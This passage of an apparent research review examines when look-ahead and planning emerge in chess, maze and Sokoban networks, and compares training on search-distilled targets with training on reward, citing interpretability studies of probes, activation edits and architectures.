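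The layers run one after another on a single position, but training adjusts all of them together over millions of positions. A late layer can therefore acquire its role early in training, while earlier layers are still changing. L12H12 may have tracked ordinary recaptures at first and only later started to carry information about follow-ups, but the finished network would look the same if the head had served look-ahead from the start.

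The layers that matter for a move can even change without any training. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes the strength it should imitate as an input. Litman removed each attention head in turn, recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed, and calculated the average depth of the effect:

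$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

Here *m* is the total change from removing the heads in layer *ℓ* one at a time. When Litman raised the rating input from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights, the average depth for knight forks of the king and queen increased by 0.88 layers, and it also increased for quiet moves and blunders. The depth at which a network computes something therefore depends partly on its input, so depth is an even poorer guide to when the network learned that computation.

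To find out when look-ahead emerged, researchers would have to patch and probe Leela's earlier networks. The 2024 study used only puzzles that its network solved, and a weak early network would solve few of them. But the work on forgotten puzzles shows that the tests can also succeed when a network plays the wrong move, as long as it gives the right one some probability. Researchers could therefore use the same puzzles for every network, though they would have to search for the relevant attention heads again in each one.

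## What maze-solving networks learn and when

A maze has no opponent, and a short program can find the correct route. Most of the mazes in these studies contain no loops, so exactly one route connects any two squares. In these mazes, a network has to choose the right branch at each fork but never has to compare two working routes. It could choose the branch by planning or by a simpler method, so solving a maze does not prove that a network searches.

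Researchers have studied three very different kinds of maze network:

| Network | Input | Output | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional agent | A picture of the maze | One move at a time | Reward |
| Transformer | A list of connected squares | The route, one square at a time | Solved mazes |
| Recurrent image network | A picture of the maze | A picture of the route | Solved mazes |

Only the work on transformers compares the growth of an internal representation with the growth of solving ability during training.

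### The cheese-seeking agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent that moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained its network, which has 15 convolutional layers, for 200 million steps. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right, so an agent could earn the reward by either seeking the cheese or heading for that corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for such a task to Hubinger.

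Mini and colleagues then looked at mazes with the cheese in other places. Sometimes the agent went to the cheese, and sometimes it headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels are most active at the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent uses these channels, researchers replaced their activations with activations from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

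They could also redirect the agent by raising just one of 32,768 activations, at the position where they wanted it to go. This worked best near the route to the top-right corner. They measured their control by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct route to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.695 per move, an agent would follow a ten-move route to the end only about 3% of the time. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably, so other parts of the network must also track it.

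These channels represent the goal's location, not the route to it. Mini and colleagues showed that researchers can move this represented goal, but they did not look for a representation of future moves, so their results don't show that the network plans.

The agent's choices seem to depend on more than how near the cheese is. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helps predict whether the agent goes to it, even after accounting for the number of steps. They conclude that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the agent's pursuit of it. But the evidence is thin, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy of their predictions only from 82.4% to 81.7%. They also analyzed 13 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese area. A longer walk made the agent less likely to seek the cheese in all 13, but a longer straight-line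 distance did so in only nine. The number of steps depends on the walls, so these networks probably extract some information about the route.

They would need some such information to solve mazes, since the branch that points toward the cheese may be a dead end. A student project on the same network, *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze Solving Policy*, found channels in the last convolutional layer that indicate which way to go. When the cheese is outside the top-right area, these channels often show the path to that area rather than to the cheese. But they may signal only the next move, like the Sokoban agent's next-action channels, which is not enough for a plan.

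All of these results come from networks at the end of training. The closest evidence on timing comes from Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, who trained a similar network to find cheese in an open room of 11 by 11 squares. They often put the cheese in the top-left corner and otherwise placed it at random. In a typical run, the agent passed through three stages:

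1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner, but went through the cheese if the cheese was on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

The agent stayed in each of the first two stages for a long time, then moved quickly to the next. With some training settings, it skipped the second stage. The researchers also measured its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. They could calculate regret exactly because the room allows only 14,520 positions, and they found that it fell in steps too.

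They explain the steps with a theory of an idealized learner that balances regret against complexity. Such a learner switches from a simple policy to a better but more complex one after about *n* episodes, where

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta G}$$

Here Δ*G* is the difference in regret and Δλ is the difference in complexity. As the theory predicts, the network's estimated complexity rose at each transition, averaging 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Nobody yet knows exactly how ordinary training relates to this idealized learner.

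The room has no inner walls, so the agent only has to compare its own position with that of the cheese. Its behaviour still changed abruptly, so a sudden improvement in a reward-trained agent is not evidence that planning has appeared. Given the corner-seeking stage, the agent in the maze study may also have learned to head for the corner first, and its training did little to discourage it from continuing.

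### Transformers that read mazes as text

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) described each maze to a transformer as text. The text lists every pair of connected squares in random order, with a semicolon after each pair, and then gives the start and the target. The transformer continues the text with the squares on the route. Each square has its own symbol, and the symbols themselves don't indicate which squares are close together.

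The researchers concentrated on two networks. *Hallway*, with about 1.2 million parameters, trained only on mazes without forks. *Jirpy*, with about 9.6 million, trained on mazes with forks. The table shows how they did on new 6-by-6 mazes with forks:

| Result | Hallway | Jirpy |
|---|---|---|
| Route reaches the target | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| Route never goes through a wall | 37.5% | 84.0% |
| Route is exactly right | 24.2% | 82.4% |
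| First step is right | 67.2% | 86.7% |
| A random later step is right, given the correct route so far | 92.2% | 99.2% |

Both networks nearly always end at the target, but they sometimes go through walls to get there. Both are also less accurate on the first step than on later ones. Many later steps only require following a corridor, so a network can get most steps right without computing the whole route. An attention head in hallway's last layer seems suited to following corridors, because it mostly reads from squares one open step from the current square.

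To look for an internal map, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the symbol just before the route begins. Each probe predicted whether one side of one square had a wall. Together, the probes could reconstruct most of the maze from jirpy's activations, and they were most accurate at layer 2 of 12.

The researchers then trained new probes at checkpoints of both networks. Hallway never developed a clear linear map. In jirpy, the map and the ability to solve mazes improved fastest in the same periods of training, and the study does not report that either came first. The researchers call these changes "grokking-like", after grokking, in which a network's performance on unfamiliar examples improves abruptly long after it has learned its training examples.

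This is the most direct evidence on timing from any maze network, but it comes from one successful network, and the researchers call it "suggestive but incomplete". They did not edit the map at any checkpoint. As with the Sokoban checkpoints, both measures might therefore have improved because the network learned something else, such as which squares are neighbours.

The probes could also have missed an earlier map. A transformer can look up each connection in the list when needed, so it does not have to collect the whole maze at a single symbol. This may be why some other transformers in the study did well without a map the probes could read, although the very best ones had one.

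Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, found that two later transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, store connections in a different place. Each has about 19 million parameters, and they solve 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, respectively. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's copy information about two connected squares to the semicolon that follows them.

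If the maze were coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's heads would mainly read squares of one colour and the other two would mainly read squares of the other. Neighbouring squares always have opposite colours, so together the heads pick up both ends of each connection.

To test whether the networks use this information, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Terry has one feature for each connection, while Stan combines a specific feature with a general one for semicolons. When they turned on a feature for a connection that was not in the maze, the network often produced a route as though the opening existed. This worked in 35% of cases for Stan, even though Stan fails when the text itself lists more connections than in training.

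Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it does not. However, adding was also the stronger edit, because the researchers set the connection's feature to its highest observed value at every semicolon, whereas a real connection normally activates its feature at only one. The comparison is also uninformative for Stan, because testing a removal required a longer list than it could handle.

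These edits show that the networks use their maps to choose routes. But the map is mainly a rearranged copy of the input, not a plan. Neither study shows how the networks get from the map to a route, or whether they have already computed the later squares when they output the first one. Spies and colleagues studied only fully trained networks, so it is also unknown when in training the networks began to use their maps.

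### Recurrent networks that fill dead ends

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained recurrent networks on small mazes and ran them for longer on larger ones. The network receives a picture of a maze and colours in the route. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021), which introduced the mazes, counts an answer as a failure if even one pixel is wrong.

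Early networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes could solve 13-by-13 ones, but their answers got worse if they ran for too long. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues largely solved this problem with DT-Net, which receives the maze again at every iteration and was trained to improve its answer from any point in a run. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested DT-Net on mazes of up to 99 by 99 squares. Though trained only on 9-by-9 mazes, it solved all 100 test mazes of each size when run for 3,000 iterations.

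DT-Net seems to use a procedure called dead-end filling. *Understanding Mesa-Optimization Using Toy Models* describes this procedure, which in each round discards every square with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the target. In the maze below, S is the start, T is the target and x marks a discarded square.

```
 Maze       Round 1    Round 4    Round 8
#######    #######    #######    #######
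#S    #    #S    #    #S    #    #S    #
### # #    ### # #    ### # #    ###x# #
#   # #    #   # #    #   # #    #xxx# #
# ### #    # ### #    #x### #    #x### #
#   #T#    #  x#T#    #xxx#T#    #xxx#T#
#######    #######    #######    #######
```

After eight rounds, only the route remains. The method fills a fork only after all but one of its branches are full. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* shows a network of the same design doing this over 40 iterations on a 33-by-33 maze. The post suggests that training favours a fast method because the network's answer may be scored after any number of iterations.

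Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net with a program that fills dead ends exactly. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, many with loops, the two gave the same answer 98.8% of the time. This includes wrong answers, which makes it stronger evidence than a high solve rate, since any correct method would give the same right answers. But the match is not perfect:

| Test mazes | DT-Net | Exact dead-end filling |
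|---|---|---|
| Larger mazes without loops | Solves all those tested | Solves all |
| 9-by-9 mazes where the start may have several openings | Solves 72% | Solves all |
| Mazes with loops | Usually leaves loops in its answer | Leaves loops in its answer |

Every square in a loop has at least two neighbours, so the rule never discards it, and extra iterations do not help. The failures with several openings at the start are harder to explain, because the rule never discards the start and additional openings should not matter. The start always had exactly one opening in DT-Net's training mazes, and the network evidently came to depend on that.

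Dead-end filling finds a route without generating possible routes or predicting where they lead, so it is not search as the Sokoban researchers define it. Yet it needs more iterations in larger mazes, and a network that uses it does better with more time. The Sokoban agent similarly needed more thinking steps in longer corridors. DT-Net therefore benefits from extra computation without comparing plans.

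DT-Net's internal state keeps changing after it has found the answer. On 98 of 100 mazes of 59 by 59 squares, the network ended up alternating indefinitely between two states, with no loss of accuracy. Continued activity in a recurrent network is therefore not evidence that the network is still working on the problem.

Knutson and colleagues also retrained DT-Net on mazes that could contain loops, which they made by opening each remaining wall between neighbouring squares with a small probability. A probability of 1% was enough to raise its accuracy sharply across the test mazes. They describe the share of training mazes with loops as tiny, but a 9-by-9 maze has 16 such walls, so at 1% about 15% of the mazes would have contained a loop. The retrained networks generalised less well to larger mazes, and the researchers could not identify the method the networks used.

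This jump appears between networks trained on different data, not during one network's training. Knutson and colleagues analyze only finished networks, as does the post on dead-end filling, so nobody knows when the procedure forms or whether the network first learns something cruder. DT-Net has only 780,000 parameters, so researchers could retrain it and compare each checkpoint with exact dead-end filling. Mazes with loops would be particularly useful because the procedure gives a recognizable wrong answer on them.

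### Recurrent reasoning models on 30-by-30 mazes

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a recurrent transformer from 2025 with 27 million parameters, solves mazes of 30 by 30 squares. It updates a low-level state often and a high-level state less often, and it refines its answer over up to 16 steps.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has largely settled its route after the first step. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that on mazes the internal states of HRM and a related model change most sharply at the beginning. Each step contains many layers of computation, so an early answer does not show whether the network searches.

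Rodrigues and Kang also replaced the low-level state with one from a different maze. From the fourth step onward, this lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, so the low-level state seems to store the unfinished route. Probes could decode properties such as whether the route was valid from both states. However, removing the directions the probes used did no more damage than removing random ones, so the network may not rely on those directions.

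These papers do not establish when HRM learns to solve mazes. The original paper, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), compares the trained network with an untrained one and finds that training makes the two states differ in how many dimensions their activity occupies, but the comparison does not show when this difference develops. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) use "grokking" to describe how HRM's answer to a single Sudoku puzzle can become correct in one step after many steps without progress. Across training, by contrast, the average benefit of each additional step on Sudoku grew steadily.

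## Learning from search compared with learning from reward

The maze transformers learned from solved mazes, while the cheese-seeking agent learned only from reward. Similarly, AlphaZero and Leela learn which moves to prefer from a search that has already examined the position, while the Sokoban DRC learns from reward alone and has to discover any planning for itself. Learning from a search plausibly makes look-ahead easier to acquire, but the existing evidence bears on this only indirectly.

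### The two training signals

For each position in its practice games, AlphaZero runs MCTS and records the share of visits π that each move received. It then trains its network to reduce

$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the network gives each move, *v* is its value estimate, *z* is the result of the game, and the last term discourages large weights θ. The middle term trains the policy on π, a search-distilled target, meaning that a search produces it and the network learns to predict it without searching. Leela's policy learns from visit shares in the same way.

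The training target is usually better than the network's own policy because the search concentrates its visits on the moves with the highest estimated value, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes this kind of training as making a fast network reproduce the output of a slow program, an idea it traces to Arthur Samuel's 1959 work. Reward still plays a part because the value estimate that guides the search is trained on game results.

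A small example shows how much more direct the search signal is. Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), but the search spends (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) of its visits on them. The gradient of the policy loss on the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, is

$$p - \pi = (0.4,\ 0.3,\ -0.7)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the third move's score and lowers the other two. This happens every time the position comes up with these values, no matter which move the agent plays.

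An agent that learns only from reward tries one move at a time. Suppose the third move leads to a return of 1 and the others to 0, and the agent correctly estimates its average return as 0.1. Its gradient then depends on the move it happens to sample:

| Move sampled | How often | Gradient on the three logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | (0.05, −0.04, −0.01) |
| Second | 40% | (−0.05, 0.06, −0.01) |
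| Third | 10% | (0.45, 0.36, −0.81) |
| Average | | (0.05, 0.04, −0.09) |

The average push toward the good move is about an eighth as strong as with the search target, and one visit in ten provides 90% of it. If the good move's probability were 1%, the push would be about one-eightieth as strong as with the search target.

The example also makes learning from reward look easier than it is, because a real return arrives later and depends on the moves in between. A sacrifice may win only with an exact follow-up. If the agent finds the sacrifice one time in ten and the follow-up one time in ten, it plays the winning line once in a hundred attempts. The search can miss the sacrifice too, since it gives few visits to moves with a low probability under the network. But when it finds the move, the network benefits immediately.

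The visit shares show which move is good but don't include the continuation that makes it good. A network could therefore learn to match them by recognizing patterns, without looking ahead. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a more explicit kind of distillation, in which researchers wrote out search trees as text and trained a language model to produce them. That model learned to imitate the steps of a search, whereas AlphaZero's and Leela's networks learn only from the results of search.

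### Hex: the search improves first

Hex is a board game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, by Lovering, Forde and colleagues, follows an AlphaZero-style agent through 21 checkpoints (20 according to an appendix) on a 9-by-9 board. It tests the agent for nine concepts that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces.

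At each checkpoint, the researchers trained probes on about 2,500 boards per concept. As a control, they trained probes on boards whose cells they had consistently shuffled. They tested whether the agent could use each concept on 100 boards per concept. For seven of the concepts, the agent would lose unless it found the right replies. The other two concern cells that are no longer worth filling, so the agent had to avoid those cells. The researchers scored the search and the policy network separately.

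The agent began to improve on these tests about halfway through training, and the search improved before the policy network. Probe accuracy also started to rise later than performance on the tests, though both levelled off near the end. Lovering and colleagues conclude that MCTS discovers the concepts and that the network absorbs them as it learns to match the search. They point out that the network could instead have learned the concepts first, by predicting who would win.

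"Discovers" may be too strong. The researchers placed the test positions close to the end of the game, where a search can find the saving reply by following the moves until somebody wins, without a concept of a bridge. The delay between the tests and the probes is also hard to interpret, because the researchers dated each improvement by a 5% rise over the starting value, and the two measures start from different baselines.

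The concepts are patterns on the current board, so the study doesn't show when look-ahead emerges during training. The researchers also did not test whether the network uses the concepts that the probes detect to choose its moves. The study does show that the situation in the worked example occurs in practice, since for part of training the search finds correct moves that the policy network does not yet prefer.

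### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches many continuations. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion training examples and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

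Their largest network has 270 million parameters. Given a position and a move, it predicts the chance of winning. To play, it evaluates each legal move and chooses the best. The finished network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. (When several moves all seemed certain to win, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them, because the network tended to wander instead of finishing the game.)

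The researchers also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela, with and without 400 simulations of MCTS per move. For their own network, the table uses its Stockfish teacher as the version with search:

| Network | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 2711 | 95.4% | 99.8% |
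| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 2470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 2858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |

All three networks lose hundreds of rating points without search. Chess masters who reviewed the 270-million-parameter network's games found that most of its losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder. In one game, its bishop captured a pawn near the enemy king, and the opponent trapped the bishop with a pawn move and won it. Seeing this required looking only a few moves ahead. The network can therefore predict the results of a search very well on average and still miss a short refutation.

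Training on evaluations from a longer search did not necessarily produce a stronger network. In smaller experiments, giving Stockfish ten times as long per evaluation left puzzle accuracy almost unchanged, at 83.3% compared with 84.0%. The form of the target had a larger effect. With equal numbers of training examples, networks that predicted values were about 250 rating points stronger than one that predicted only Stockfish's best move, although the value networks also had the advantage of evaluating every legal move before choosing. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the best move alone discards too much information about the alternatives. Visit shares keep some of that information.

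Later networks have narrowed the gap. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) distilled Leela's search into a 191-million-parameter transformer. The transformer chooses a move in a single pass and uses less than a fiftieth of the computation of the 270-million-parameter network. It was rated 2374 in a tournament where the larger network was rated 2299. Such ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the 270-million-parameter network at 2505, below a version half its size.

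Search can still greatly improve a network's play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a network with 6.3 million parameters was rated 3251 with 100,000 searches per move and 1658 without search.

All these ratings describe finished networks, and they don't show how the networks choose their moves.

### Better targets and better positions

A search can help a network learn in two ways. It provides better targets, and it also plays better moves during practice, which lead to different positions. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these effects in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game and searches within it. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban and Go on a 9-by-9 board. The table gives each version's median score, where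 0 is a random policy and 100 is the full system:

| Where the agent used a full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to make targets) | 46.7 |
| Training targets only | 68.5 |
| Choosing moves during training only | 66.7 |
| Both, but not in the final test | 90.3 |
| Both, and in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Searching at test time added little on most tasks, although it was crucial in Go. In Sokoban and Go, better targets helped more than better positions, which fits the idea that search is especially useful for learning moves whose value becomes clear only later.

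Even in Sokoban and Go, agents performed reasonably well when they searched only two steps ahead during training, though deeper search trees helped. Shallow search can work because it scores its last positions with the network's value estimate. As training improves that estimate, training targets distilled from a two-step search can favour a move whose benefit comes much later, even if no search ever followed the whole line.

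Hamrick and colleagues compared scores and did not examine what the policy networks represented. Their weakest version still used a model to look one step ahead, so it was not a purely reward-trained agent like the DRC. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the original MuZero paper, made a more direct comparison on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers replaced MuZero's training objective with a standard model-free one and removed the search. The new agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. But it also played the final test without search, which may explain part of the difference.

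Learning from reward sometimes works better than imitation. *From Imitation to Interaction* (2026) found that, in the card game Schnapsen, learning from reward gave a network much better estimates of its moves than supervised imitation did. The imitating network learned from a fixed set of recorded games and could not correct its own mistakes.

### Reward training after distillation

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) combined learning from search with learning from reward. The researchers started with a Leela network that had learned from search and trained it for another 2,000 steps on games against itself, without search. To keep it from settling on a few moves too early, they penalized it for abandoning moves that the original network rated highly.

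The extra training raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9% and slightly improved playing strength. The researchers then looked at 6,840 positions where the original network had chosen a wrong move, and counted how often the new one chose correctly:

| Original probability of the correct move | Positions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
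| Over 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

The worked example predicts this, since an agent can learn from reward only about moves it tries. Other causes probably contribute. Moves with a low initial probability may be harder to understand, the training was short, and the penalty kept the new network close to the old one. These exact puzzles also seldom come up in the network's own games, so it must be generalizing from similar positions.

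Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela sometimes computes a winning move in its middle layers and then overrides it. Miłosz and colleagues suggest that reward training may restore these moves. They did not compare the two networks' internals, so the improvement could instead come from better look-ahead or better pattern recognition.

The control experiment gives a reason not to use puzzle scores to measure planning. Training the same original network directly on puzzle solutions raised its puzzle accuracy to 96.8% but lowered its rating by 258 points.

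### Does distillation make look-ahead easier to learn?

There is a strong case that distillation helps networks learn good moves. Search targets give a clearer signal than reward, the search in Hex found correct moves before the policy network did, and MuZero learned better with search-based targets. If looking ahead is the best way for a network to predict the moves that search chooses, training on those moves should also encourage look-ahead.

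However, a clearer signal also makes patterns easier to learn. A network that receives the right answer in millions of positions might memorize what winning sacrifices look like and have little need to work out the follow-up. The tactical blunders of the searchless networks are consistent with this. A reward-trained agent has fewer answers to copy and learns from the results of its own moves, so it could benefit more from a general procedure.

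The DRC that Bush and colleagues studied learned to plan from reward alone, so targets distilled from search are not necessary for planning. Training on such targets might still have produced the same ability sooner.

Comparing the DRC with Leela cannot settle the question, because the two networks differ in almost everything else:

| | Sokoban DRC | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Game | One player, fixed rules for every outcome | Two players, with an opponent who replies |
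| Policy learns from | Reward | Visit shares from MCTS |
| Training positions | Reached by the network's own moves | Reached by moves the search chose |
| Parameters | 1.29 million | 109 million |
| Architecture | Recurrent, with memory between moves | Transformer, with one pass per position |
| Evidence about timing | Probes and thinking steps at checkpoints | None for look-ahead |

Leela might be able to store patterns that a DRC could not, simply because it is larger. The future is also harder to represent in chess, because a good plan has to allow for the opponent's different possible replies.

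No published study appears to have trained one architecture on one game both from search and from reward, and then compared the resulting networks' internals. *Vejde* (2025) comes close. It trained one kind of agent to imitate a planning program and, separately, to learn from reward, using the same sets of problems for both, but it compared only the agents' scores.

Sokoban would suit the missing experiment because researchers already know how to find and edit a DRC's plans. They could train one group of DRCs on reward and another on MCTS visit shares, with several random seeds in each. Both groups should learn from positions that the network's own moves reach, so that only the training target differs. In a third group, the search could also choose the moves, which would show how much the change in positions matters.

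The researchers would then repeat the probes and route edits at each checkpoint. They should compare networks at equal solve rates as well as at equal numbers of environment steps, since the search-trained group would probably improve faster at everything. If the search-trained group's plans began to control its moves at a lower solve rate than in the reward-trained group, distillation would have made planning easier to learn. If it solved as many levels but its plans were weaker or appeared later, the search would mainly have helped it learn patterns. The researchers should also account for computation, because a search with 25 simulations per move runs the network many more times than an agent that acts directly.

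## Network size, depth and recurrence

A network can only use a plan if its architecture allows enough computation to form one before it acts. For convolutional networks, part of this limit is easy to calculate.

### How fast a plan can spread

A 3-by-3 convolution moves information by one square, so a network that traces a route of *n* squares one square at a time needs about *n* convolutions in sequence. DRC(D,N) runs *D* × *N* layers per move, so tracing the route from one end takes at least

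$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{D\,N} \right\rceil \text{ moves}$$

A signal needs two moves to travel an 18-square route in DRC(3,3) and 18 moves in DRC(1,1), which runs a single layer once per move. This limit matters mainly for routes that bend around walls. A signal that ignores walls and can move diagonally crosses an 8-by-8 playing area in seven layers, which is less than one move of DRC(3,3).

Growing the route from both ends halves the time until the two parts meet. But they meet in the middle, and the connection can't affect the first push until a signal gets back to the box. If that signal follows the route, the total is about *n* layers again. Pool-and-inject could shorten the return trip, but a board-wide mean or maximum does not indicate where the two parts met, and the DRC of Guez and colleagues eventually performed just as well without pool-and-inject.

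In the corridor levels, the fully trained DRC(3,3) extends its plans by about four squares per thinking step, far below the limit. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) suggest that the network duplicates its path channels across layers so that a plan can advance one square in each layer. They list box-movement channels for left and right in all three layers, but for up and down in only two. Vertical routes may therefore advance at most two squares per tick, unless the combined path channels make up for the missing ones.

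Extra thinking steps do not help with every long route. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on zig-zag levels of increasing size. It solved levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. Its internal representation of a route weakens with distance. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25 squares and also let the network solve the 40-by-40 dead-end level.

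### Stacking layers and repeating them

The table compares Sokoban agents at the end of training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for 2 billion steps and tested them with six thinking steps, while Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 100 million and used five.

| Agent | Parameters | Training steps | Unfiltered levels solved | Medium levels solved | Gain from thinking, medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
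| DRC(3,3) | 1.29 million | 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 4.7 points |
| DRC(1,1) | 0.99 million | 2 billion | 89.4% | 28.1% | 5.8 points |
| ResNet | 3.07 million | 2 billion | 97.9% | 59.4% | None possible |
| DRC(9,1) | Not given | 100 million | 94.2% | Not given | 5.3 points |
| DRC(1,9) | Not given | 100 million | 84.9% | Not given | 0.8 points |

DRC(1,1) gains slightly more from thinking than DRC(3,3), but it has far more failures to fix. Thinking eliminates 8% of its failures on medium levels and 2% on hard levels, compared with 20% and 12% for DRC(3,3). The propagation limit helps explain the difference. Six thinking steps give DRC(1,1) only six more layers of computation, fewer than DRC(3,3) runs before its first move.

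DRC(1,1) also seems to make shorter plans than DRC(3,3). A box-direction probe predicts its next few pushes well, but predicts distant pushes less well than the DRC(3,3) probe does. Levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer solutions for DRC(3,3), but not for DRC(1,1). DRC(1,1) does still pace in cycles, and thinking steps remove about 60% of its early cycles, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3).

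The comparison probably makes DRC(1,1) look worse than it is. Its training was unstable, and its learning curve did not match the one Guez and colleagues published. The medium set is also biased against it, because the memoryless network that filtered the set was another DRC(1,1). That network solved around 95% of ordinary levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(1,1) solved only 89.4% with its memory intact.

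A network that runs one recurrent layer per move and keeps no memory between moves cannot trace a long route square by square. It can still respond to distant squares, because its final layers receive input from the whole board at once. A high solve rate on unfiltered levels is therefore poor evidence of planning.

DRC(3,3), DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) all run nine layers per move, so they have the same propagation limit, but they differ in how often they reuse their weights. DRC(1,9) applies one layer nine times. Its gain of 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance, since it amounts to only eight levels if Bush and colleagues used 1,000, as they did elsewhere. Yet probes decoded its plans well, and those plans became more accurate during thinking steps. Targeted edits also redirected the agent much more often than random ones.

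A network can therefore have a plan that it refines and acts on, yet solve hardly any more levels when given extra computation before acting. One possible reason is that DRC(1,9) has only one layer to do every job, whereas DRC(3,3) seems to detect conflicts between its plans in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. DRC(1,9)'s short training may also contribute.

DRC(9,1) benefits from thinking time but takes more moves to form a plan than the other two networks. If it extends its box plans only in layers 6 to 8, where probes can read them, a planned route can grow by about three squares per move instead of nine.

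Guez and colleagues found that DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but reached a similar level with longer training, and that repeating a single layer was less effective. When they trained directly on medium levels for a billion steps, DRC(9,1) solved 94% of them and DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%. Several ticks per move seem to speed up learning, but a network can do without them if it has enough layers.

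### Networks with and without built-in planning

Guez and colleagues also compared the DRC with other architectures, including three that imitate a planning algorithm. The table shows the share of unfiltered test levels each architecture solved at two points in training.

| Architecture | Design | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Recurrent, with a memory for each square | 80% | 99% |
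| ResNet | Deep convolutional network without memory | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Plain convolutional network without memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | Recurrent, with one memory for the whole board | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Builds a tree of possible futures | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Repeats a standard calculation of how valuable each square is | 12% | 56% |

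Built-in planning did not help in Sokoban, at least in the versions tested. It did help early in training on a simpler task, where the agent walks to a goal on a 32-by-32 grid with obstacles. After a million steps, VIN, which has planning built in, solved 80% of these grids and the DRC solved 30%. After 10 million steps, the DRC was slightly ahead, with 99% to VIN's 97%. VIN's built-in calculation suits a single walker, whereas Sokoban also requires the agent to move boxes around each other.

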